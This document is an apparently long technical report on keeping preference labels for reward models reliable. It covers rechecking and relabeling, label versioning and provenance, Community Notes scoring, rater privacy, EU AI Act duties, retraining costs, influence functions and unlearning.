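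Rechecking only the labels that differ from a reward model's predictions misses the pairs where both are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the reward model is also wrong on 20% of the pairs, independently of the label errors. Both are wrong on 40 pairs, which nobody rechecks. They disagree on 320 pairs. If a new judge who is right 85% of the time relabels those, 48 of them will still be wrong, so the total number of wrong labels falls from 200 to 88.

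But if the new judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the reward model, it will agree with the model on all 320 pairs. The total is then 200 errors again, all of which the model already makes. AI judges often share errors, so the developer should also have people check a random sample of the pairs on which the label and the model agree.

### People helped by AI

Liu and colleagues had the same raters check three comparable sets of pairs, each with a different amount of support, and found that the raters did much better with the right help.

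| What the raters had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new checking | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| A full protocol with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

The protocol required raters to use a search engine for factual questions and to have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Before any checking, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided raters could be chance. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is too large to be chance.

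Showing raters an AI model's answer is riskier. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers labeled themes in quotes from community conversations. Five people judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, they chose 81–87% of them, even when the screen said the suggestions came from AI.

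The workers felt more confident but took longer, spending 66–79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without suggestions, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as before, so such checks wouldn't reveal the suggestions' influence.

The suggestions increased the number of quotes assigned to one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, from 4 to 19. GPT-4's measured performance rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect, although its answers were the same. Nobody knew the true labels, so some changes may have been improvements. But a developer who estimates reliability from agreement would judge the workers more reliable simply because they had followed the same suggestions.

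The two studies are compatible because a search engine gives raters evidence, while a suggested label gives them the answer. But Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often their raters simply adopted an AI assistant's view. A sensible precaution is to record each rater's own answer before showing them an AI judgment, and to store both.

### Replacing the training examples themselves

New judgments can also improve other training data. Before training on comparisons, developers usually train a model on demonstrations, which are example answers for it to imitate. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied training when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. They mostly used small models to supervise larger ones on mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions.

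Training on bad demonstrations worked fairly well, and the larger models became better than their supervisors. But adding DPO on unreliable comparisons gave little or no gain, and sometimes made the model worse. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was small, the model learned the supervisor's mistakes, and when it was large, the model couldn't change enough to correct what the bad demonstrations had taught it. DPO improved the model when the comparisons came from a perfect judge.

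Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it didn't see, so that it can't simply repeat errors it has memorized.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the stored one.
4. Replace the stored answer if the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
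5. Train a fresh model on the updated data and repeat.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 stored answers are correct, and the models' new answers are correct half the time, whether or not the stored answer is correct. The new answers would fix 300 errors and introduce 200. A supervisor who recognizes the correct answer 70% of the time would accept 210 of the fixes and 60 of the new errors, for a net gain of 150 correct answers. The 15% limit would spread this gain over several rounds.

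A weak supervisor can improve the data only if the new answers are good enough. If 60% of the stored answers and 40% of the new ones were correct, a supervisor who is right 60% of the time would accept three new errors for every two fixes.

Refinement beat DPO in all four tests with model supervisors. Replacing answers without asking the supervisor made the models worse, so even unreliable comparisons were useful. Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Refinement again did better. In one case, a writer explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another person replaced this with a model's correct explanation.

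People accepted fewer of the models' answers in the second round, so the benefit may shrink over time. The study also tested only DPO, and training with a separate reward model might be less sensitive to unreliable comparisons. Still, the result gives developers whose raters turn out to be weak a reason to devote some of the new judgments to the demonstrations.

### New raters and new instructions

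Even an excellent new rater may be following different instructions from the original rater. Suppose the developer has since rewritten its instructions in a way that reverses the correct answer on one pair in ten. If new raters apply the new instructions to the guesser's 5,000 pairs, the correct answer will change on about 500 of them. Similar pairs elsewhere in the collection will keep their old labels, so the reward model will train on contradictory examples.

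The developer can give the new raters the old instructions, or apply the new instructions to every affected pair in the collection. To check whether the standard has changed in practice, it can mix in some pairs already judged by raters it still trusts. If the old and new raters are both right 84% of the time, they should agree on about 73% of these pairs under the same instructions, and on about 68.5% if the correct answer has reversed on one pair in ten. With 200 such pairs, chance moves the agreement rate by about three points in either direction, so the developer could easily miss the change, but it would probably notice with 1,000.

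## Freezing labels and recording their provenance

Suppose that in March a developer relabels the pairs judged by a rater who was guessing, in April lowers two other raters' weights, and in May rewrites the instructions. In June, a new reward model scores higher than February's model did. The new model may be better, or the changed labels may just agree with it more often. Freezing the derived labels avoids this confusion but keeps known mistakes in use.

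### What a developer gains and loses by freezing

Frozen labels make results reproducible. If a file of comparisons changes but keeps its name, nobody can rebuild last year's reward model from it or work out why that model behaved as it did.

Freezing test labels also lets developers compare model versions fairly. Suppose a reward model agrees with 720 of 1,000 test labels, and the developer then reverses 60 of them. If the model agreed with 20 of those 60 before the reversal, it agrees with the other 40 afterward, and its score rises from 72% to 74% even though the model hasn't changed.

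Once a label is frozen, people who dislike it can't change it by adding votes or altering old ones. Freezing also saves the developer from constant revision, because a label with a probability near one half could otherwise keep flipping as new votes arrive.

Freezing labels keeps known errors, such as those of a rater who guessed, in the training data for every later reward model. Errors in a frozen test set can also make a worse reward model outscore a better one. If 50 of 1,000 test labels are wrong, a reward model that judges every pair correctly scores 95%, while one that has learned the old raters' mistakes can score 100%. A developer can avoid this misranking by keeping the old test labels, issuing the corrected ones as a new version, and scoring both models on both versions.

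### How Community Notes decides whose ratings count

Community Notes, a program on the social network X, recalculates its labels for a while and then freezes them. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The ratings are the stored judgments, and each note's status is the label derived from them. A note starts as "needs more ratings" and can become "not helpful" or "helpful". X displays helpful notes under the post.

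X wants to display notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the main scoring model, which predicts each rating as:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If people on one side like a note and people on the other don't, the model attributes most of the difference to viewpoint. A note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, among other conditions. X refits the model every hour, on about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, so a note's score can change even if it gets no new ratings.

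X also scores the raters. An older version of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives this formula:

rater score = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of the rater's valid ratings (defined below), s is the number of those that matched the note's eventual status, and h is the number of notes that the rater called helpful although other raters had marked them strongly as harassment or abuse. X first fits the model to all eligible ratings, scores the raters, and then fits the model again using only ratings from raters who score at least 0.66 and meet a few other conditions.

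A rater with 14 matches out of 20 scores 0.70 and is included. If the next two ratings don't match, the score falls to 14/22, or 0.64, and the second fit leaves out all of this rater's ratings, including the 14 that matched. The revised reliability estimate changes the rater's weight from one to zero. According to *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper by the team that built the program, such filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings.

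A rating counts as valid only if the rater submitted it within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X publishes the ratings after that. For newer notes, it must also come before the note first receives a status other than "needs more ratings". If the status later switches between "helpful" and "not helpful", ratings made before the latest switch count.

A late rating still affects the note, but it doesn't improve the rater's score. Without this rule, anyone could earn a perfect score by looking up a hundred old notes and copying their statuses. AI developers face the same problem when raters can see an earlier label or an AI suggestion. To apply a similar rule, a developer must record when each rater answered and when the result first became visible.

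The rule prevents copying, but raters can still guess what the majority will decide. In September 2022, the program began to reward ratings that matched a note's eventual status. New contributors now need a rating score of five before they can write notes (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

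The researchers interpret this as raters conforming to the majority. Longtime raters' positions shifted more than newcomers' did, which supports this interpretation, although X also changed owners that October. Conformity would bias the stored ratings themselves, and no later reweighting could recover what those raters thought.

The filter may also do little against biased raters. In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), polarization and bias affected the algorithm's errors in much the same way with the filter on or off.

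### When a note's status locks

According to X's guide for contributors, a note may appear and then disappear as new ratings come in, but its status is "locked after 2 weeks." A contributor quoted this passage in a note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024). In November 2026, Laprevotte describes the same rule, under which a note's status becomes permanent two weeks after the note is created.

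X also tries to avoid displaying notes that will soon disappear. According to a March 2025 change to its documentation, X holds back every note for at least 30 minutes, and for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. The delay gives more people time to rate the note.

Many displayed notes still lose their helpful status. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 437,396 notes with about 35 million ratings from more than 583,000 people. X displayed 43,782 of these notes (10%), and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. Notes about health or politics were more likely to lose it, as were notes on posts by people with many followers.

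Displaying a note also changes who rates it and how. The number of ratings immediately rose by 17% for notes that kept their status and by 90% for notes that later lost it. Most of the new ratings were positive, even for the notes that lost their status. Raters whose past ratings resembled the note writer's became more positive, while raters who had usually disagreed with the writer became more negative. The scoring model treats such a split as a difference in viewpoint, so a note can gain more positive than negative ratings and still lose its status.

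### New ratings and revised raters

A note can lose its status because people have added ratings or because the model has changed its view of the people who had already rated it. Laprevotte writes the note's score in a form that makes both effects easy to calculate:

note score = (sum of adjusted ratings) / (number of ratings + 8.97)

An adjusted rating is the rating minus the average, the rater's generosity and the effect of viewpoint. The 8.97 has about the same effect as adding nine ratings of zero, so notes with few ratings need stronger support.

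For example, 30 ratings with an adjusted average of 0.53 give a score of 15.9/38.97, or 0.41, and X displays the note. The note can then disappear in either of two ways, even if the model's other estimates stay the same:

| What happens next | Calculation | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more people rate the note, with an adjusted average of 0.30 | 18.9 / 48.97 | 0.39 |
| Nobody rates the note, but two supporters with adjusted ratings of 0.80 fall below the rater cutoff | 14.3 / 36.97 | 0.39 |

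In the second case, the raters' answers on other notes removed this one.

Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ratings that people with similar or opposed views had submitted after display, and the scores of the vanished notes rose substantially. Leaving out only the opposed raters had the largest effect. But each rerun also re-estimated the raters' generosity and viewpoints, so the score changes combine the effect of removing ratings with the effect of re-estimating raters. The researchers didn't measure how many of the 13,202 notes disappeared in each way, and they didn't report how many would have kept their status in the reruns.

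X publishes the ratings and the code, so researchers could separate the effect of updated rater estimates from the effect of new ratings. In one run, they could keep each note's ratings as they were when X first displayed it and update only the estimates of the raters. In a second run, they could keep those estimates fixed and add only the new ratings.

Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarized voting explains the disappearances better than poor note quality does. The reruns support this only partly, because removing mostly negative ratings would raise a note's score even if the criticism were fair. Chance probably contributes too, because a note appears when its estimated score first passes the threshold. Some notes pass partly because their early ratings were unusually favorable, and their scores fall as more ratings arrive.

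Another result suggests that later ratings contain information about quality. Laprevotte tested a rule that selects a note for publication when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of at least five notes that X has already published. Out of 857,256 notes, the rule selected 35,945 that X had not published. People to whom X had shown these notes at random rated them helpful 85.8% of the time.

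About a third of the notes added before the lock would have failed the same rule on the evidence available at lock time, and these were rated helpful only 82.6% of the time. Deciding only at the lock would add 22,351 notes with a score of 91.0%. Freezing a label as soon as it passes the threshold therefore keeps weaker decisions that waiting would exclude.

Locking protects notes from later attacks. In Laprevotte's attack tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4% of the targeted notes under X's current system. But if an attack succeeds before the deadline, locking preserves its result, so a developer should check for coordinated voting before freezing labels.

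### How notes differ from training labels

A two-week deadline makes sense for notes because a correction matters most while people are still reading the post. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that a note reduced reposts by about 50% if it appeared within 12 hours, but by less than 10% after about 48 hours. Removing a bad note a month later would therefore help few readers. But a wrong training label can do as much harm in next year's reward model as in this year's, so the same deadline would do little for a developer and could preserve errors for years.

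Manipulation is also a weaker reason to freeze training labels. A displayed note attracts votes from people who want to keep or remove it, while most raters of AI responses never find out which label the developer stored. The risk returns if raters can see the current label or choose which items to judge.

But a change in one rater's reliability can affect training labels more than it affects X's published notes. In Laprevotte's data, those notes had a median of 57 ratings, so losing one rater rarely matters unless the score is close to the threshold. When a preference comparison has only one vote, losing that rater leaves no human evidence.

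### A freeze that the developer can undo

Developers can keep the benefits of freezing without making errors permanent by leaving the raw judgments unchanged and storing each set of derived labels as a dated version, along with the reliability estimates used to produce it. One model can stay on version 4 of the labels while another trains on version 5. Developers can then undo a change by switching back to an earlier version, without having to reconstruct it.

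When a rater corrects an answer, the developer adds a new record that points to the old one. Meta's version of Community Notes is stricter because contributors can't change or remove their ratings, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*. Chuai and colleagues warn that their copy of X's data may lack ratings that people later edited or removed. Without those ratings, nobody can fully check why a note had a particular status on a given day.

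The table shows a sample record for one preference comparison. All the values are invented.

| Field | Sample value | Revision that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment ID | J-20417 | Withdrawing this judgment and no other |
| Item ID, linked to the exact prompt and responses | P-3381 | Sending the same pair to a new rater |
| Rater ID | R-118 | Reweighting all votes from a guesser |
| Answer as given | Left response, slightly better | Restoring preference strengths that the derived label left out |
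| Position on screen | Response 1 on the left | Discounting a rater who always picks the left response |
| Time | February 4, 2026, 10:42 UTC | Limiting a revision to the period of a lapse |
| Instructions | Version 7 | Revising only judgments made under an old standard |
| Tools and help | Search engine, no AI suggestion | Discounting votes that followed the same AI suggestion |
| Reason for assignment | Random sample | Estimating reliability without bias from targeted rechecks |
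| Replaces | None | Correcting an answer while keeping the original |

For an AI judge, the rater ID has to identify the exact model version, prompt and settings. Otherwise, if a company updates the model under the same name, the developer would combine two different raters into one reliability estimate.

A developer can easily forget why it assigned particular pairs for rechecking. Suppose a rater is right on 900 of 1,000 pairs, and the developer rechecks only the pairs on which a reward model disagrees with the rater. If the model is wrong on 20% of the pairs, independently of the rater, it disagrees with 180 of the rater's correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones. The rater is right on only 69% of these 260 pairs (180/260), compared with 90% of the full set. A developer who later forgets how it chose the pairs would mistake 69% for the rater's overall accuracy and cut the rater's weight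 unnecessarily.

The derived label needs its own record. In the next table, the three raters from the Dawid-Skene example judge a preference comparison. R-118 prefers response 1, and the other two prefer response 2.

| Field | Version 4 | Version 5 | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 1, 2026 | June 1, 2026 | Restoring the labels that an earlier model used |
| Judgments used | J-20417, J-20592, J-20633 | The same three | Finding every label that a withdrawn vote affected |
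| Reliability estimates | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | Explaining why a label changed when no vote did |
| Method and settings | Dawid-Skene, even prior, code 2.3 | The same | Separating a change of method from new evidence |
| P(response 1 is better) | 0.30 | 0.80 | Finding uncertain labels, or training on probabilities |
| Derived label | Response 2 | Response 1 | Measuring how many answers changed |

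The votes, the method and the settings are the same in both versions, so the revised reliability estimates must have caused the change. If the developer had stored only the label, it would know that response 1 had replaced response 2 but not why. The developer should also record which label version each model was trained on, so that it can find the models a correction affects.

Developers need to record both when they made a reliability estimate and what period it describes. For example, a developer may learn in June that a rater was careless throughout April. The new estimate dates from June but applies only to the April judgments. With both dates, the developer can look up what it believed about those judgments when it trained a model in May, as well as what it believes now.

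Community Notes stores much of this. Each public rating has a rater ID, a note ID and a time. X also publishes a status history. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* shows the history of a single note, including a field for when it first left "needs more ratings". The code is also public, which matters because the rules have changed. On February 28, 2022, for example, the platform replaced simple majority rule with the model that takes viewpoints into account, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). A "helpful" status from before that date means something different from a later one.

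The public data don't include past estimates of raters' generosity and viewpoints, so Alimohammadi and colleagues had to rerun X's code on all the ratings available up to each week to study how raters changed. They repeated the analysis with a later version of the code to check that their findings held. Chuai and colleagues used the version from the time of their data and matched 99.8% of the official statuses. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because X never displayed 90% of the notes, but it suggests that raw votes and the right code can recover most labels. Laprevotte's own version of the main scoring model reproduced X's results only moderately well. Storing the estimates with the labels avoids the need to reconstruct them.

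### Existing formats for provenance

Several existing formats cover parts of this record. Datasheets for datasets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are written answers to a standard list of questions about how and why people made a dataset. One question is whether the creators saved the raw data as well as the cleaned and labeled data. Others cover later corrections and whether older versions will remain available.

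CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz and colleagues introduced in 2022, focuses on the raters. Its questions cover how the developer wrote the task, chose and paid the raters, picked a platform, analyzed disagreement and plans to maintain the dataset. Good answers would help a developer judge, for example, whether raters were extending its own judgment or representing a community. But both formats describe a whole dataset in prose, so a program can't use them to find the 5,000 comparisons from one guesser.

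Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and columns in a standard way so that programs can load them without custom code. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for the labeling instructions, the number of judgments per item, the raters' demographics and any automatic labeling tools. A developer could also use Croissant to declare which column contains the rater ID, provided the IDs were stored in the first place.

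W3C PROV, a 2013 provenance standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, is the closest match for versioned labels. It describes entities (such as judgments and labels), the activities that produced or used them, and the agents responsible. In the example, version 5 of the label is an entity derived from three judgments and a set of reliability estimates. A run of the Dawid-Skene program generated it, and it is a revision of version 4. A program can follow these links from a withdrawn judgment to every label and model that depended on it. But PROV doesn't specify which details of a judgment to record, so a developer still needs a list like the one in the first table.

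A team can use these formats together, with a datasheet and a CrowdWorkSheet to explain the collection to people, Croissant to describe the files, and PROV to connect individual votes to label versions. A small team could get most of the benefit from a few database tables, as long as it never overwrites a row.

### Rater identifiers and privacy

Among public preference datasets, MultiPref, PRISM and the comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarization project include rater identifiers, while Anthropic's public comparisons and HelpSteer2 don't. Five examples are too few to estimate how common identifiers are, but some of the best-known datasets lack them, so outsiders can't remove a particular rater's votes from those datasets. The original developers may still have the identifiers and could revise the data themselves.

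There are good reasons to leave rater identifiers out of a public release. A code such as R-118 hides a rater's name but links all of that rater's judgments, including answers about politics, religion or sex. Someone who identifies the rater from one judgment can then attribute all the others to the same person, and the longer the code stays in use, the more they can learn.

Community Notes shows how provenance records might reveal who a rater is. People can download an archive of their own X account, and Princeton University's *Data Collection Details* says it lists the note ID, answer and time of every note rating they have submitted. The public ratings contain the same kinds of details, with a long code in place of the rater's name. Anyone who obtained a person's archive could probably match a few ratings to the public data, find that person's code and read the rest of their rating history.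 X's model also estimates each rater's viewpoint from that history.

Anonymity can also improve how people behave. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study that found that after the program stopped linking contributors' activity to their public profiles, contributors posted more often on X, and their posts became more neutral and better in quality. Raters who expect their judgments to be published under their names may answer more cautiously, which would make the data less useful.

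A developer can reduce the risk by giving each rater a random code and storing the names in a separate table that few people can open. When it no longer needs the names for payment or contact, it can delete that table and still reweight R-118's judgments. After that, it could no longer tell if a banned rater had come back under a new code.

Giving each rater a new code for every project offers more protection, but it also splits up the evidence about the rater's reliability. For a rater who is right 90% of the time, 20 test items from one project measure accuracy to within about seven percentage points. Combining 200 items from ten projects reduces the uncertainty to about two points. One compromise is to use a stable code internally and a different code in each public release.

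Developers usually still have legal duties after replacing names with codes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally treats coded records as personal data for an organization that can still link them to people. It also limits how long organizations may keep such data and gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances.

A policy of never overwriting judgments needs an exception for erasure. The developer can delete the judgment and leave a dated record of the deletion that contains no personal details. The developer should expect labels to change when it next recalculates them, because the deleted judgment will no longer count.

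### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires suitable practices for managing the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems, including data preparation such as "annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation." Developers must consider where the data came from, what it is supposed to measure, and which biases or gaps it might contain. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, complete and free of errors for its intended purpose.

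The article doesn't prescribe a method for estimating reliability, require a rater ID on every judgment or forbid freezing. But freezing labels that the developer knows are wrong would be hard to defend if correcting them were practical. Dated label versions would help the developer show what it knew, when it learned it and how it responded.

Many systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and migration are high-risk because of what they do, with exceptions for some narrow tasks. A system that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine or medical device, is also high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. Preference comparisons used to train a high-risk system are part of its training data, so Article 10 covers them.

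An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk merely because its developer trained it on human preferences. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which include documenting the type and origin of their training data and how they selected and cleaned it, although some open-source models are exempt.

Providers of high-risk systems must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into use. Where relevant, the documentation must describe the labeling procedures, but it doesn't have to name individual raters. A developer can therefore keep its account of how it made and revised the labels and delete the table of names much sooner.

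## What it costs to carry a revision through

A developer who kept the raw votes can often compute new labels within minutes, but retraining and retesting the models takes far more time and money. Full retraining costs about the same whether the revision changed 500 labels or 50,000.

### The bill, stage by stage

Recomputing labels from votes takes little compute. Dawid-Skene took 11 seconds on the document data described earlier. Comparisons with only one vote require more, because the developer also needs a reward model's prediction for each pair.

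The usual estimate for training is 6 operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or part of one). Computing the model's output takes two of these, and working out how to change each parameter takes the other four. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters and one million comparisons of 2,000 tokens each, counting both responses, one pass through the data takes:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ × 2,000 = 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

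At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 GPU, the training run takes 240,000 seconds, or 67 GPU-hours. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $670. Scoring the same comparisons without training takes a third as long, about 22 GPU-hours.

Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference judgment at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of one from an AI model at less than a cent. Collecting new human judgments on all one million pairs would therefore cost at least $1 million, about 1,500 times as much as training the reward model on them.

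The price of a human judgment varies with the difficulty of the work. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), checking a TikTok comment for hate speech cost 8.3 cents. *JudgmentBench* (2026) values about 3,070 expert judgments of legal work at $48,500, or roughly $16 each. Unreliable raters also raise the price. The crowdworkers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard many of their answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33.

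Training the policy takes longer than training the reward model because it requires repeatedly generating new responses, one token at a time. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, timed both stages for a model with one billion parameters on eight A100 GPUs. The reward model took 42 minutes and the policy took 507, about 12 times as long. At the same ratio, the policy in the 8-billion-parameter example would need about 800 GPU-hours, or $8,000. This estimate is rough because the ratio depends on how many responses the policy generates and how long they are.

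DPO needs no reward model, but it takes about 8 operations per parameter per token because the starting model also has to process each response. Training on the same data with DPO would take about 89 GPU-hours.

Finally, the developer has to repeat its evaluations and safety tests, because the new policy may behave differently from the old one. Automated tests can be cheap, but tests that need skilled people are expensive. In OpenAI's GDPval, each comparison took a professional over an hour. At an assumed $100 an hour, 500 such comparisons would cost at least $50,000, six times as much as the policy run.

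| Stage | Cost in the example | Reweight | Relabel | Freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect new human judgments | $1 or more per pair | No | Yes | No |
| Compute new weights or labels | Seconds to 22 GPU-hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retrain the reward model | 67 GPU-hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retrain the policy | About 800 GPU-hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeat evaluations and safety tests | $50,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

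Reweighting and relabeling differ only in the first row. The other rows total about $59,000, so relabeling the guesser's 5,000 pairs would add less than a tenth to the bill at $1 per pair and nearly double it at $10. Freezing involves none of these stages.

### Continuing from the old model

The developer can continue training the old model on revised data instead of starting over. If 100,000 comparisons were enough, the reward model would need 7 GPU-hours instead of 67. That saves only about $600, so shortcuts matter more for the policy. The developer still needs to run tests with any shortcut.

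In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, De Santana and Cordeiro (2026) compared full retraining with five shortcuts for image classifiers that had learned from wrong labels. One test used about 310,000 pictures of food, roughly 20% of them mislabeled. The best shortcut gave every suspect picture a random label and continued training for ten passes. It took 41 minutes instead of 422, and the resulting model was right 73.1% of the time, 1.1 points less than the fully retrained one. They ran each method only once on this dataset. In most of their other tests, continuing training on just the clean pictures also worked well.

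For comparisons from a rater who was guessing, the equivalent of a random label would be a target probability of one half. Training on that target would push the model away from whatever it had memorized about those pairs.

Full retraining isn't always the right target. In another test, 60% of the training pictures showed things outside the ten categories and had arbitrary labels. A network trained on everything was right 95.1% of the time, while one retrained without those pictures was right only 91.0%. The researchers think the extra pictures helped the network learn useful visual features. A reward model usually starts from a language model that has already learned from far more text, so deleting comparisons from a rater who guessed would probably do less harm.

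In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied a problem closer to removing one rater. In their simulations, several scripted users took turns correcting a robot. The researchers then reran the whole history without one user, which gave them the robot that a perfect removal should produce.

Further training with the remaining users didn't fully remove the unwanted user's habits. One habit was to carry objects through a particular gap in a wall. At first, the robot used that gap 66 percentage points more often than it should have. After eight more rounds of training, the difference was still 10 points, because training kept reusing the removed user's stored corrections. When the researchers deleted those corrections, the difference fell to 1 point. A developer who continues from an old reward model should therefore keep the guesser's comparisons out of later training data.

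Deleting one user's corrections and retraining on the rest in a single mixed pass also missed the target, because it lost the original order of training. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order came as close to the target as random variation allowed, at least when users had corrected the robot by taking full control. Order matters little for a reward model trained in one shuffled pass, but a developer who trains in successive rounds should record the order and random seeds of the updates.

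When users only nudged the robot, no method fully worked for moderate nudges. Each recorded correction contained part of the robot's own action, which the removed user had helped to shape. Preference data collected in rounds can have a milder form of this problem. If a guesser's first-round votes shaped the policy, other raters then judged that policy's responses. Their votes may be good, but the guesser still affected which pairs they saw.

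### Influence functions

Before paying for a run, a developer can estimate how much a rater's judgments affect the reward model. An influence function estimates how the model's loss on a small set of trusted comparisons would change if one stored comparison counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of trusted loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the comparison's loss)

A gradient gives the rate at which a loss changes with each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts one comparison's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if that comparison had more weight. A positive influence means giving the comparison more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

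If the developer changes a comparison's weight from 1 to w, the trusted loss changes by about (w − 1) × influence / N, where N is the number of stored comparisons. To estimate the effect of removing a rater, the developer sets w to zero for each of that rater's comparisons and adds up the changes. If the guesser's 5,000 comparisons had an average influence of 2 in a collection of one million, removing them would lower the trusted loss by about 0.01.

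For 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it in full. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) reports that even approximations take a lot of computation at small scales. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues reduced the computation and storage needed by training only 42 million added parameters and compressing each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and computing all the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

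At that speed, a million comparisons would take about 111 hours, so influence functions may not be faster than retraining the reward model once. The hardware differs from that in the example above, so the times are only roughly comparable. Influence functions save more time when the developer has questions about many raters. Retraining 200 times, leaving out a different rater each time, would take over 13,000 GPU-hours, while one set of influence scores covers all 200 raters.

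Min and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons, using a trusted set in which the better response was short. People then reviewed the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores and judged 47 mislabeled, 38 correctly labeled and 15 ties. Among 100 random comparisons, they judged 13 mislabeled. The scores are therefore better for choosing pairs to recheck than for reversing labels automatically.

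The trusted set also has to resemble the stored data. When the researchers planted labels that favored longer responses, the method ranked a planted label above an ordinary one 80% of the time. The rate fell to 62%, compared with 50% by chance, when the trusted comparisons came from a different collection.

Estimates of a whole person's influence may be less reliable. Pathak and Krishna ranked six robot users by their influence on the robot's behavior and compared the rankings with the true effects of removing each user. For users who took full control, a quick gradient-based estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.11. Counting each user's relevant corrections did better (0.24), as did retraining without each user (0.25). Random variation in the true effects may explain some of these low correlations. Retraining identified one clearly harmful user among three in 85–95% of runs, so a developer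 may be able to find a very bad rater without being able to rank the others.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) suggests using the same mathematics to update the model directly. To remove one comparison, the update would be:

new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹ × (gradient of the comparison's loss) / N

For a corrected label, the developer would replace the gradient with the old label's gradient minus the new label's. The paper proposes these updates as future work, so they aren't yet a substitute for retraining.

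### Unlearning

Machine unlearning methods remove the influence of some data from a trained model without full retraining. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also covers corrected data, where the model has to unlearn the old version and learn the new one, as relabeling requires.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training backward on the bad data. It's a poor fit for preference comparisons because each has only two answers, so training away from one means training toward the other. Since half of a guesser's labels are right, gradient ascent would teach the model the wrong answer on about 2,500 of the 5,000 pairs.

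Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The size of each correction is one minus the model's probability for the recorded preference, so it grows from 0.5 to 0.9 as that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1. In ordinary training on the reversed label, the correction would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1 over the same range. This may be one reason gradient ascent was the weakest method on ordinary label errors in de Santana and Cordeiro's tests. In Pathak and Krishna's simulated robot arm, gradient ascent lowered the success rate from 76% to 54%.

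Even so, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, got good results with gradient ascent on human preference data. They collected responses to 500 prompts from each policy they had trained with RLHF, and about a quarter of the responses were unsatisfactory. They then looked for the stored comparisons that best explained those responses and found between 836 and 1,073, or 2.2–2.4% of the reward model's training data.

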